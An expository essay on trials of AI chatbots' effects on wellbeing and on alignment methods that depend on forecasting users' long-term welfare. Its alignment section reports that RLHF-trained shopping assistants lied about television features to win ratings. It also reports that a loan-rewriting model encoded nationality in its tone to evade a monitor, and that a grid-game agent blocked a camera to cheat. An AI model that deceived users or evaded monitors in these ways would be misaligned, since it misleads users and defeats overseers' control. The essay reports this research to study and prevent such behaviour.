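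The trial randomly assigned how participants talked to the chatbot, but not how long they talked to it. Any link between longer use and loneliness may therefore not be causal, since a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to chat. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

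*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI for companionship predicts lower wellbeing, apparently because users have less contact with people. Unless people are randomly assigned to use a companion, this link does not establish that using one lowers wellbeing. People whose friendships are failing may turn to an AI companion and would have become unhappier even without one.

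A newer trial avoids the problem by taking AI away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid the participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and blocked the sites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

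Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. People in the 14-day group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change measurably at either point.

This is the best evidence that ordinary AI use can make people lonelier, but it isn't conclusive. Participants knew which group they were in. The 14-day group was also more likely to finish the main study (86 per cent, compared with 74 per cent of the others), though adjusting for dropouts gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out many of those who value it most.

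Heavy users in the trial gained no more from stopping than light users did. If the link between heavy use and loneliness arose because time spent with AI makes people lonely, heavy users should have gained most. However, people who had held a ChatGPT account longest did gain more.

### Chatbots designed to help

The most favourable results come from chatbots built to improve mental health. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), Cachia, Zhao and colleagues tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. They gave it to a random half of 486 American students for six weeks in 2024, while the rest stayed on a waiting list. By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive emotions. They also gained slightly in belonging and resilience, and their loneliness fell faster. Depression,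 anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts. The researchers registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to pick out good results afterwards. But with this many outcomes and most of the significant p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, one or two of the gains may be due to chance.

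*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested a chatbot called *overit* on 254 adults who had been through a break-up. In a single session of about 20 minutes, the chatbot drew out beliefs such as "I'm not good enough" and challenged them. A control group only filled in surveys. After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. A third of the participants had dropped out by then. After about five weeks, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3 points, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations.

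The chatbot group's advantage shrank mostly because the control group kept recovering while the chatbot group held its gains. The chatbot may therefore have sped up an improvement that would have happened anyway. Earlier improvement is still worth having, but a forecaster who assumed that the first week's effect would last would have overestimated the benefit at five weeks by a factor of two or more.

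People with more serious problems may gain more. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues of Therabot, a therapy chatbot. The trial enrolled adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. Symptoms fell more among those given Therabot than among those on a waiting list.

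In the longest trial, however, access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a year (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). About one in eight women have depressive symptoms around childbirth (Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*), so unless a trial selects people with symptoms, most participants have little room to improve.

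### Why the results differ

The comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. The table shows trials that compared a chatbot with something other than a different version of itself.

| Trial | Purpose of the chatbot | Comparison group | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | Therapy | Waiting list | Fewer symptoms |
| Cachia and colleagues | Wellbeing | Waiting list | Small gains |
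| Menzel and colleagues | Recovery from a break-up | Surveys only | Less distress |
| Luettgau and colleagues | General | Chat about hobbies | No difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Companionship | Word games | No difference |
| Li | Companionship | Daily journal | No difference |

People on a waiting list know that they are missing out, while those with the app may feel better because someone is offering help. Giving the comparison group something to do, such as a journal or a game, removes part of that advantage. But the chatbots in the table that beat their comparison groups were also the only ones built for a therapeutic purpose. These trials therefore can't show whether the chatbot's design or the weak comparison produced the gains.

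A trial could separate the two by comparing a therapeutic chatbot with a general one. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used this design, with ChatGPT as the general chatbot and a third group that only completed assessments. It was a pilot with 185 people, about 60 per group, so it could reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more.

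Reviews of trials are also inconclusive. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* covers 14 studies and finds consistent short-term falls in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In one study, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more than students who received only information. Woebot followed scripted rules, so this result is weak evidence about language models. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, describes a review of generative AI that found a modest fall in depressive symptoms, but the trials were too weak to show whether the technology caused it. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials on loneliness with a total of 190 people. It estimated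 a fall of 0.67 standard deviations, but the uncertainty range ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm.

### People helped, people harmed and newer models

An average effect of zero can hide large effects in both directions. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan business owners an assistant based on GPT‑4 and followed them for five months (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly do nearly 10 per cent worse, and it may have helped those that had been doing well by more than 15 per cent.

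The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which suggestions they acted on. An adviser that gave everyone sound general suggestions could therefore harm people who were bad at choosing among them. But differences between subgroups often fail to reappear in later trials, and profit is only one part of welfare.

Luettgau and colleagues looked for hidden harm by counting people whose depression or anxiety rose past a clinical threshold. About 6 to 8 per cent did in every group. Such similar rates are reassuring but, as in the long-running trials, they don't rule out harm to some people offset by help to others. The researchers had also filtered out harmful replies, and they tested single conversations with members of the general public, who face different risks from people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for months.

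Developers have since released much more capable models than GPT‑4o and Llama 3.1. A newer model might give better advice or be better at persuading people to follow bad advice, so the trials' results may not apply to it. Longer trials would make this problem worse, because the model tested in a ten-year trial would be ten years old by the end.

Results about a trait, such as warmth, may stay relevant longer than results about one product. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched their steered model at a steering strength of λ = 0.28, and people became most attached to the version at λ = 0.5.

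## Alignment methods that depend on foreseeing welfare

In several of the chatbot trials, people felt better immediately after a conversation but were no better off weeks later. Developers who use RLHF train mostly on ratings given right after the conversation. To train a model to improve later welfare, they must either wait to measure it or forecast it. Waiting takes years, and by then they will have replaced the model. Most proposals therefore depend on a forecast, which may come from early measurements, a simulator, a human overseer or the assistant itself.

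### Training for long-term wellbeing

Denton and colleagues criticise short-sighted training in four areas: how people think, how they get on with others, how they feel and how they see themselves. In each, they contrast a benefit users notice at once with a harm that may build up over months. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI but gradually lost expertise. A specialist rating a single reply would have noticed the time saved but not the lost skill.

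Many of the other harms they list are only possibilities, and controlled trials of chatbots have mostly found small average effects or none. But their argument requires only that ratings sometimes differ from later results, and the trials of flattering and friendly chatbots support that.

A longer horizon doesn't help if developers measure the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues draw this lesson from recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media and video sites. Companies first built these systems to win clicks and likes. When clicks proved a poor guide to users' longer-term interests, companies began to pursue "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, which people also do when they can't put an app down.

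Researchers can measure welfare more directly by having people keep diaries or by surveying them repeatedly. Denton and colleagues concede that these methods are hard to scale. The results also tend to arrive after developers have built the model and rarely influence its training.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to actively support human flourishing, in ways that users choose, as well as avoid harm. Their team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because long-term data are hard to collect, they propose short-term measures that might predict flourishing, such as whether people feel more competent, more in control of their lives and closer to others. They would also measure whether an AI that helps with a task builds the user's ability to do it alone.

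These measures are surrogates, and they can mislead, as early employment does when people have rushed into unsuitable jobs. Flattery can make people feel more competent without making them so. Measuring too early can also miss an effect. In the trial that paid people to give up AI assistants, the gain in felt competence became clear only two weeks after the break had ended. A test of skill is less likely to mislead, because it checks whether a user can write the code alone, but no such test shows whether someone should leave a job.

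Developers could check a surrogate by changing a model for a random half of its users, then following both halves for several years. They might have to repeat the check for later models, because the surrogate might not work as well if a new model raised people's sense of competence in a different way, such as through more skilful flattery.

Training for long-term wellbeing also risks paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues write that people "routinely misjudge what will make them better off", which is a reason not to train only on what users want now, but an AI wouldn't necessarily judge better. Laukkonen and colleagues would let users choose between an assistant that simply follows instructions and one that holds them to their long-term goals. Users would then pick the goal, but they would still get bad advice if the assistant's forecasts were bad. Denton and colleagues want developers to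 state whose welfare they are training for, over what horizon and by which values. The choice of values could decide what advice an assistant gives someone like the musician considering a job in a bank.

### Rating replies instead of results

Developers also need to test whether training has worked. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,229 questions on seven areas of life, including health, relationships, money and faith. About 70 per cent of the questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy and moral philosophy. The rest are requests for advice.

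Language models acting as expert judges score the advice on 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply is actionable. Nobody followed the advice, so the benchmark measures only whether a reply looks likely to help. Clear, practical advice to quit could score well even if quitting would leave the user worse off.

The scoring may also discourage models from admitting ignorance, because a reply that defers to someone else or doesn't answer gets the same minimum score as a harmful one. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores in seven areas, so it also depends on which areas are included. OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 72 out of 100, but would have scored 78 without faith and spirituality, where it scored only 43.

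### Hindsight simulation

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, address a weakness of RLHF. People who rate advice before acting on it must guess how it will turn out, and the assistant's own words influence that guess. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television will be delighted to hear that a cheap set has 8K resolution, and will discover that it doesn't only when it arrives. If developers train on ratings given before then, they reward the lie. In hindsight simulation, evaluators see a simulated outcome before they give their rating.

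In symbols, let z be the evaluator's state of mind after the conversation and s the facts, such as whether the television has 8K resolution. Let U(s, z) be the utility to expect if the facts are s and the person acts as someone in state of mind z would. The foresight value averages this over the evaluator's own beliefs b about the facts:

V(foresight) = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z).

The hindsight value averages it over the beliefs P of a simulator, or "world model", that hasn't seen the conversation:

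V(hindsight) = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s).

A lie can change b but not P. Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, one without it is worth −1, and no purchase is worth 0. The set lacks 8K, but a lie leaves the customer 90 per cent sure that it has it. The foresight value of buying is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the lie scores higher than an honest reply that leads to no purchase, which scores 0. If an unreliable simulator wrongly reports 20 per cent of the time that the set has 8K, the hindsight value of buying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the honest reply scores higher.

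The training loop has five steps.

1. The assistant, which can see a table of facts about three products, talks to a simulated customer who can't see it.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. The simulator produces an outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement.
4. An evaluator compares two such interactions, with their outcomes, and picks the better one.
5. The researchers train the assistant towards the replies that evaluators preferred.

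Evaluators in the RLHF comparison chose without seeing an outcome. Liang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as both the simulated human and the simulator. They trained smaller Llama models as assistants for shopping, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses, with 10,000 comparisons for each task. Each option had a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a course's certificate, though a feature was sometimes unspecified.

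The researchers scored each result for true utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something unsuitable scored −1. If the customer bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,250 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000 scored 0.8.

The table gives results for the shopping task with a 7-billion-parameter assistant. PPO and DPO are two standard ways of training on comparisons. PPO first builds a model of the evaluators' preferences and then trains the assistant on that model's scores, while DPO uses the comparisons directly. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

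| Training | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight simulation with PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| RLHF with DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight simulation with DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As RLHF training went on, ratings rose while true utility fell. In one conversation, the RLHF assistant falsely claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, whereas the assistant trained with hindsight said that none did. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

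The researchers then tested shopping assistants on 200 real people. Half used a model trained with RLHF, and the other half used a model trained with hindsight. Participants chose questions from a short menu and read replies the model had written in advance. Immediately afterwards, both groups were about equally satisfied, averaging 3.74 out of 5 for RLHF and 3.69 for hindsight. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the RLHF average fell to 2.65, while the hindsight average was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for RLHF and 0.43 for hindsight, and 64 per cent of the RLHF group regretted their purchase, compared with 23 per cent of the hindsight group.

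This is good evidence that ratings given too early can train a model to mislead people, and that showing raters the outcomes first can prevent it. The effect also carried over a little to other subjects. The researchers trained the RLHF and hindsight versions only on shopping, but on one set of tests for made-up facts, the hindsight version scored 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the RLHF version and 0.44 for the original model.

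### What a flawed simulator can and can't do

A simulator can remove the incentive to lie without being very accurate, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. In the television example, lying raises the assistant's expected rating only if the simulator wrongly reports 8K more than half the time. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small assistant's own model, which predicted outcomes less accurately, true utility under PPO was still 0.12, compared with −0.71 under RLHF. The assistant may still gain from flattery, because evaluators also remember the conversation when they give their rating.

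Even without an incentive to lie, the simulated outcome can be wrong. Suppose a developer trained a simulator on the records of the 1,000 workers, which lacked data on savings and so made quitting look beneficial when it was harmful. Evaluators would see happier simulated futures after advice to quit and prefer that advice, so the assistant could learn to give harmful advice without making false claims about the job market or the user's finances.

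An evaluator who compares two pieces of advice by their simulated results relies on a forecast of their effects. In the shopping task, the effect was easy to work out because the researchers could immediately check a product's suitability against the table of facts, so they could show that hindsight training had raised true utility. A developer who simulated users' lives ten years on would have no such table, and could see simulated satisfaction rise throughout training without knowing whether real satisfaction would rise too.

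Liang and colleagues also prove that more hindsight brings ratings closer to the ideal. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards range from r(min) to r(max), then stopping after N further steps changes the estimated difference between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r(max) − r(min)) / (1 − γ).

For example, suppose each step is a year, γ = 0.9, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two lives can then differ by at most 10 in total discounted reward. An evaluator who sees this year and the next could miss a difference of up to 8.1, while one who sees ten years beyond this one could miss at most 3.1. However, the proof assumes that evaluators see the outcomes correctly, and a simulator is likely to make more mistakes about the tenth year than the first. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complicated chains of cause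 and effect over long periods.

### Relying on an overseer's foresight

Hindsight simulation relieves evaluators of the need to predict outcomes, whereas *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) relies on their predictions. The paper addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI agent may learn a plan spanning many steps that earns high rewards without doing what its developers want, and that no human understands well enough to notice.

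In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state s learns to choose the action a that maximises its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains it to maximise only

r(immediate) + r(approval),

where r(approval) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gains nothing by arranging high rewards for later steps, so it learns long-range plans only as far as the overseer approves of each step.

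In one test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone without the monitor detecting it. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

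A personal adviser could similarly hack its rewards by gradually making users dependent on it so that they rate it highly later. MONA would remove the incentive to plan this, unless the overseer approved of the individual steps. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, MONA would not stop an assistant from flattering people, because flattery needs only a single reply.

MONA works less well when the overseer's judgement is weak. Farquhar and colleagues measured this in a simple grid game, where an agent had to push one box into a hole but could cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. To simulate weaker judgement, they added random noise to correct estimates of each move's future value. The noisier the estimates, the more often an agent trained one step at a time failed at the task. Letting it optimise over more steps restored its performance, but too many steps brought back the cheating.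 Even with heavy noise, the researchers found an intermediate number of steps that avoided both problems.

That result is less reassuring for welfare, because people's mistakes about it are systematic. For example, they tend to overlook adaptation. An overseer who judges changes by their initial effect would rate a move with a large but short-lived benefit above a change with a smaller but lasting one, and the agent would learn to recommend the move. The developer also couldn't easily find the right number of steps to optimise over, because a developer can't directly see that an adviser has made someone's life worse, whereas the researchers could see when the agent had cheated in the grid game.

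Learning from results is also difficult under MONA. Overseers may take their time, consult prediction markets or commission research, but their approval must not depend on what happened after the agent acted. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a second, fixed model completed the loan task, the hidden hints about nationality returned. An overseer with mistaken beliefs about what makes people happy would therefore need another way to correct those beliefs, such as trials of similar advice.

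However well an agent trained with MONA could forecast, it would be limited by what its overseers understand. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a move by AlphaGo, an AI that plays the board game Go. Top players thought the move was a blunder but later recognised it as brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Similarly, if an AI correctly foresaw that quitting would help a user, but its overseers couldn't follow the reasons, they wouldn't approve of it recommending that. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, and see it as preparation for AI far more capable than people.

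They argue that keeping outcomes out of the feedback for such systems, and dealing with flattery by other means, would be safer. For the advice that today's systems give on purchases, where anyone can soon check the outcome, the evidence favours hindsight simulation. For advice on how to live, the choice is between a simulator's forecasts and an overseer's, and neither has been shown to be accurate over many years.

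### Written principles

Developers also write down how they want their models to treat users. Some of these principles require much more foresight than others.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' wellbeing, "giving appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user". Taken literally, this could require forecasting a person's whole future, but Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid paternalism by drawing on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about how to be a good presence in someone's life. The document lists flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as examples of what people generally see as harmful, and honesty and support for personal growth as examples of real care.

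Following this advice requires a belief about what usually helps people, which is closer to a forecast of the average effect than of the effect on one person. Such beliefs can be wrong. The counsellors in the Massachusetts trial also tried to support boys' growth, and the boys they helped seem to have fared worse.

Other parts of the constitution are more demanding. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", so Claude may have to predict the user's later judgement. Asking users what they want can help, since someone who says they want to learn to program probably won't be glad later that Claude wrote all their code. Asking helps less when relying on Claude could change what the person values. Askell and colleagues also want people to leave conversations "feeling better off", which is easier to observe but was a poor guide in the trials to how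 people felt weeks later.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes as a framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". To do that, an assistant must work out which facts and options matter to the user, but it doesn't have to predict which option will make them happiest. The February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), also allowed a model to push back politely when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". That takes more foresight, because the model has to judge whether the request would do harm.

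A principle has little effect if training rewards something else. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the company released a flattering update to GPT‑4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Whether developers need to foresee individual lives

The table compares what each approach requires.

| Approach | Who must foresee | What they must foresee | Horizon | What goes wrong if they can't |
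|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People who rate replies | Whether the advice will turn out well | Until its consequences arrive | The model learns to sound helpful |
| Early measures of flourishing | Researchers who choose the measures | Which early changes lead to later welfare | Months or years | The measures improve but welfare doesn't |
| Hindsight simulation | The simulator | What follows from each piece of advice | As long as the simulation runs | The model recommends whatever the simulator overrates |
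| MONA | The overseer | The future value of each step | As far ahead as the step has effects | The model repeats the overseer's mistakes and misses good advice that the overseer can't recognise |
| Written principles | The assistant | What usually helps people, and sometimes what will help this user | Varies with the principle | The assistant interferes needlessly or fails to warn |

Defenders of these approaches could reply that the most serious harms are common and easy to foresee. An assistant doesn't need a detailed forecast to discourage someone from cutting off all their friends, or to warn that long unemployment usually keeps hurting people. This is a good reason to train models to avoid such harms, but it does little to help a user choose between two reasonable jobs.

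They could also argue that developers only need to know average effects. A company sets one model's behaviour for millions of people, so a change that made users slightly happier on average could be worthwhile even if nobody knew which users had benefited. That is true, and randomised trials can measure such averages. But most trials of AI advice have been short, and an average can hide serious harm to some users.

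Given models' recent success with economics trials, simulators and AI overseers will probably get better at foreseeing average effects. But some events come without warning, and checking a simulator's ten-year forecasts would take ten years.

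## What happens when a system chooses by weak forecasts

An AI system that forecasts the effects of several actions will normally recommend the one with the highest forecast. If the forecasts are weak, that action will probably do much less good than forecast, even if the system's forecasts are right on average across all the actions.

Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). An action can rank first because it is good or because the forecaster overrated it, so the highest forecast tends to be too high. In one of their examples, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high.

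The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ more, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. If the three true values are 1 apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 on average and belongs to the best option 73 per cent of the time. If they are 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. The 2006 paper gave much smaller overestimates, 0.22 and 0.05, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

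### Ten actions and a weak forecast

Suppose a user could take any of ten actions, and an adviser forecasts how much each would change the user's welfare compared with doing nothing. The true effects are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each forecast equals the true effect plus random noise, and the squared correlation between forecasts and true effects is 0.05. The 0.05 is illustrative, because nobody can measure this correlation for effects on individuals. The curse follows from these assumptions in four steps.

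1. The squared correlation is the share of the forecasts' variance that comes from the true effects. The true effects have a variance of 1, so the forecasts have a variance of 1/0.05 = 20 and a standard deviation of √20 = 4.47.
2. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest forecast therefore averages 1.54 × 4.47 = 6.9.
3. Among actions with the same forecast, the average true effect is 0.05 times that forecast. The chosen action therefore brings an average benefit of 0.05 × 6.9 = 0.34.
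4. True effects still vary around that average, with a standard deviation of about 0.98. Roughly 36 per cent of people who take the chosen action therefore end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

Weak forecasts are better than picking an action at random, which would bring no benefit on average and leave 50 per cent of people worse off. Perfect forecasts would bring a benefit of 1.54. The weak ones achieve 22 per cent of that, because the benefit is proportional to the correlation (√0.05 = 0.22), not to its square. Raising the squared correlation fourfold, to 0.20, would therefore only double the benefit.

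A more capable system might compare far more actions. With forecasts of the same quality, both the benefit and the exaggeration would grow.

| Actions compared | Average highest forecast | Average benefit of choosing it | People worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.13 | 45% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.34 | 36% |
| 30 | 9.1 | 0.46 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 14.5 | 0.72 | 23% |

Considering more actions helps here because the noise is normally distributed, so very large errors almost never occur. Suppose instead that a fault makes one forecast in 100 too high by 50 points. Among 1,000 actions, about ten would have the fault, and the system would choose one of them. The average benefit of the chosen action would fall from 0.72 to about 0.34, while its forecast benefit would be about 57. Developers who train a model on a simulator's forecasts are in effect searching through a vast number of possible replies,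 so they could run into rare faults of this kind.

### Shrinking the forecasts

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what one would have expected before making it. When effects and noise are normally distributed, this means pulling the forecast towards the average effect m:

corrected forecast = m + r × (forecast − m),

where the reliability r is

r = Var(true effects) / (Var(true effects) + Var(noise)).

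In the example, m is 0 and r is 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. Multiplying the highest forecast of 6.9 by 0.05 gives 0.34, which is the average benefit people actually get. Shrinkage also raises the forecasts' R² across all ten actions from −18, which is far worse than forecasting no effect every time, to 0.05.

If all the forecasts are equally reliable, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the system will still recommend the same action. But it can change whether the action seems worthwhile. Suppose the action is moving to another city, and the upheaval is known to reduce welfare by 0.5, which the forecast left out. A benefit of 6.9 would outweigh that loss, but a benefit of 0.34 would not.

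When reliabilities differ, correcting the forecasts can also change how the options rank. Suppose an adviser forecasts a benefit of 3 from emigrating, with a reliability of 0.05, and a benefit of 0.5 from treatment for insomnia, with a reliability of 0.5. Multiplying each benefit by its reliability gives corrected forecasts of 0.15 for emigrating and 0.25 for the treatment, so the adviser should recommend the treatment.

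Without this correction, a system tends to choose the options that are least understood. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), a post about choosing charities, simulates a choice between well-studied and speculative projects. Both kinds save the same number of lives on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates are four times as large. A donor who picks the highest estimate chooses a speculative project 93 per cent of the time, usually wrongly. The donor would save nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative projects. Drastic changes to a person's life may resemble these projects, because few trials have tested such changes.

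### Why the reliability is hard to know

Shrinkage requires an estimate of how reliable the forecasts are. Forecasters usually get one by comparing past forecasts with what happened, but that doesn't work for effects on individuals.

In Vivalt's test on economics trials, GPT‑6 Astra's forecasts of average effects accounted for about half of the variation in those effects, after allowing for sampling noise. An adviser who therefore used a reliability of 0.5 for one user's welfare in ten years would probably shrink the forecasts far too little, because the trials measured effects on groups, often after much less than ten years.

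Small mistakes about reliability can also change the advice. In the example above, emigrating overtakes the insomnia treatment if the reliability of the emigration forecast is above 0.083 instead of 0.05. No existing evidence on long-run individual effects is precise enough to distinguish 0.05 from 0.10. Online companies face this difficulty even after running thousands of trials. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that such corrections are sensitive to prior assumptions, arguably most of all when analysts look only at the winners.

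A model's reliability may also differ between where developers measured it and where people use it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a sepsis prediction tool that the company Epic released in 2017 and that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Epic had claimed that the tool would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't between 76 and 83 per cent of the time. A 2021 study put the figure at 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A similar fault in forecasts of welfare ten years ahead would take far longer to find.

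Shrinkage corrects for random noise but not for a mistake that favours one kind of action. If a model overrates every option that involves quitting because its data leave out people's savings, multiplying all the forecasts by the same number will still leave those options too high in the ranking.

Practitioners still have to choose some correction. *The best cause will disappoint you* reports that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, multiplies its estimates for deworming by 0.13 to allow for doubts about whether the original findings would replicate. It makes this correction even though researchers have tested deworming in trials.

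### Weak forecasts can help a large group

If 10,000 people each took the top-ranked of their ten actions, the average benefit would be 0.34, with a standard error of 0.01. An organisation that helps many people can therefore do a lot of good even if its forecast for each person is very weak.

Many governments use weak outcome forecasts to decide whom to help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, trained a model on German labour records to forecast how long new jobseekers would stay out of work. They trained it on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015, since an employment office would also have had to rely on earlier data. The model's R² was 0.15. In about 15 per cent of cases, people were out of work for more than a year. An office that screened the 10 per cent of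 jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would have found 28 per cent of those cases, and one that screened 25 per cent would have found 56 per cent.

Among 1,000 jobseekers, about 150 would be out of work for over a year. Screening 100 people at random would find 15 of them, while screening the 100 the model ranked highest would find 42. The other 58 would have found work within a year anyway, but an unnecessary offer of help does them little harm. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that false alarms do no harm at all, and their case for using such forecasts depends on that assumption.

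They also compared the value of better forecasts with that of screening more people. Their measure is

(extra share of cases found by screening more people) / (extra share found by forecasting better),

when the share of people screened and the R² rise by the same small amount. In a model with normally distributed outcomes, this ratio is at least 1 if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the office can screen no more people than are at risk. (The result covers at-risk groups of between 3 and 50 per cent of the population.) A ratio of 2 means that screening more people is the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much.

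Better forecasts matter most when R² is close to 0 or close to 1. The ten-action example shows the first case, since the benefit rises with the square root of R² and the first few hundredths therefore add the most. A simple model may therefore be good enough. In the German data, a decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper reduced the share of cases found by only 1 to 8 per cent. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023), an earlier theoretical paper, adds another alternative, which is to spend the money on making the help more effective.

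Wisconsin's warnings about likely dropouts had little or no effect on students, which suggests that individual forecasts are sometimes unnecessary. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) question how much such forecasts add where severe inequality drives outcomes. In a segregated state, the school a child attends already indicates much of the child's risk of dropping out. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools or districts would predict dropouts just as reliably and give officials a clearer way to raise graduation rates.

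The forecasts may also have had little effect because schools didn't know what to do with them. According to Liu and colleagues, the state gave schools no guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student will fail doesn't help unless someone then offers tutoring or money.

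### Drastic acts on one person

For one person, an average benefit of 0.34 is a gamble. Compared with doing nothing, the recommended action has a 36 per cent chance of making them worse off, and about a 9 per cent chance of making them worse off by more than a standard deviation. Someone who cares only about the expected result should still accept the gamble if it involves no guaranteed loss. But drastic actions usually do involve guaranteed losses, such as leaving friends behind, and a corrected forecast benefit this small will rarely outweigh them. Drastic actions are also hard to undo if the forecast proves wrong.

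An adviser with a million users can expect the gains to outweigh the losses overall, but about 360,000 of them would be worse off, and other people's gains don't compensate them. The gamble is much easier to defend if users know the odds and can refuse than if an institution decides for them.

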